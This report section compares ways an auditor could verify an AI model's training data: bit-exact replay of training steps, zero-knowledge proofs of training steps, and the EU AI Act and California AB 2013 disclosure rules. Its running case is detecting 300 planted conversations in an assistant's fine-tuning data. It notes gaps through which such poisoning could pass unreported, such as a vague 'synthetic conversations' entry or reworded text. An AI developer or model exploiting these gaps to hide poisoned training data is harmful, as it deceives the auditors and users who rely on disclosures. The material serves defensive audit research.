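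Repeating an update would be more conclusive if the result had to match the original exactly, but normally it doesn't, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

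In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer gives the auditor extra information to remove the effect of the rounding differences. The auditor repeats the training only if a client suspects something is wrong.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the training calculation identical on different hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and fixed the order of every sum and every batch. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. Even a single undeclared conversation in the training data would show up if someone replayed the step that used it.

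Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. Replaying a typical step would take roughly 15 minutes on one H100, and the run had about 85,000 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

Their method relies on public data, but the storage company could let inspectors repeat parts of its training in private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. The company would have to send its data there, though the public would never see it.

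### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The company would first commit to its data and weights, usually by publishing short strings that prevent it from changing them later. It could then prove that each training step used the committed data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can combine these proofs into a single certificate for the whole run.

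These proofs are still very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scaled to models with 13 billion parameters by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Proving one step on one example took between 122 and 249 seconds, depending on the model. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a finished proof took less than four seconds.

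Covering all 3.8 million fine-tuning examples would take about 129,000 GPU-hours, or $390,000, even at the fastest proving time, which was for a 3-billion-parameter model. That excludes the commitments and is about 2,000 times as long as computing the examples' gradients on the assistant.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving how well a finished model performs on texts that the auditor chooses. They estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, and an auditor with the weights could run the test themselves.

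*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. A hospital could use this to check that a model was based on authorised records. The storage auditor would need to know that the company had used no other data, which is harder to prove.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Would it catch 300 undeclared conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3 per cent more compute, plus any repeated segments | Probably not |
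| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | Up to 19 per cent more training time | Usually, if the company spread them out |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the training time | Yes, if someone replays the affected steps |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion, one example at a time | Minutes of GPU time per example | Yes, if the company has to prove every step |

The company has to plan for any of these methods before training, so they can't help with an assistant already released without suitable records. They also don't show whether the declared data are harmless. An auditor would still have to search them, and should check that the files match those the company committed to.

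### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-weight models aren't exempt. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but requires little detail. Developers give the amount of text in broad ranges, so the assistant's 15 trillion tokens would appear as "more than 10 trillion". They also name large public datasets and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A general description is enough for private and generated data.

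California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic data.

Neither law would give an auditor a candidate set, because neither requires a developer to publish any of the text. The European list of domains could help the auditor choose web pages for a proxy corpus. Developers must also name certain AI models they used to generate training data, which could help the auditor trace a bias inherited from another model. But a developer might disclose the 300 planted conversations only as part of a line such as "synthetic conversations for instruction tuning".

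More detailed disclosure would be harder to define. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that a developer could report its data by dataset, document, paragraph or exact passage. If the rules counted only close matches in wording, a developer could use a text without having to report it.

A law could help auditors more without making the text public. It could require developers to register a hash of every training file before releasing a model, keep the files, and let an approved inspector search them. The inspector could tell if a developer had changed or deleted a registered file, but would still need one of the methods above to detect a file the developer never registered.
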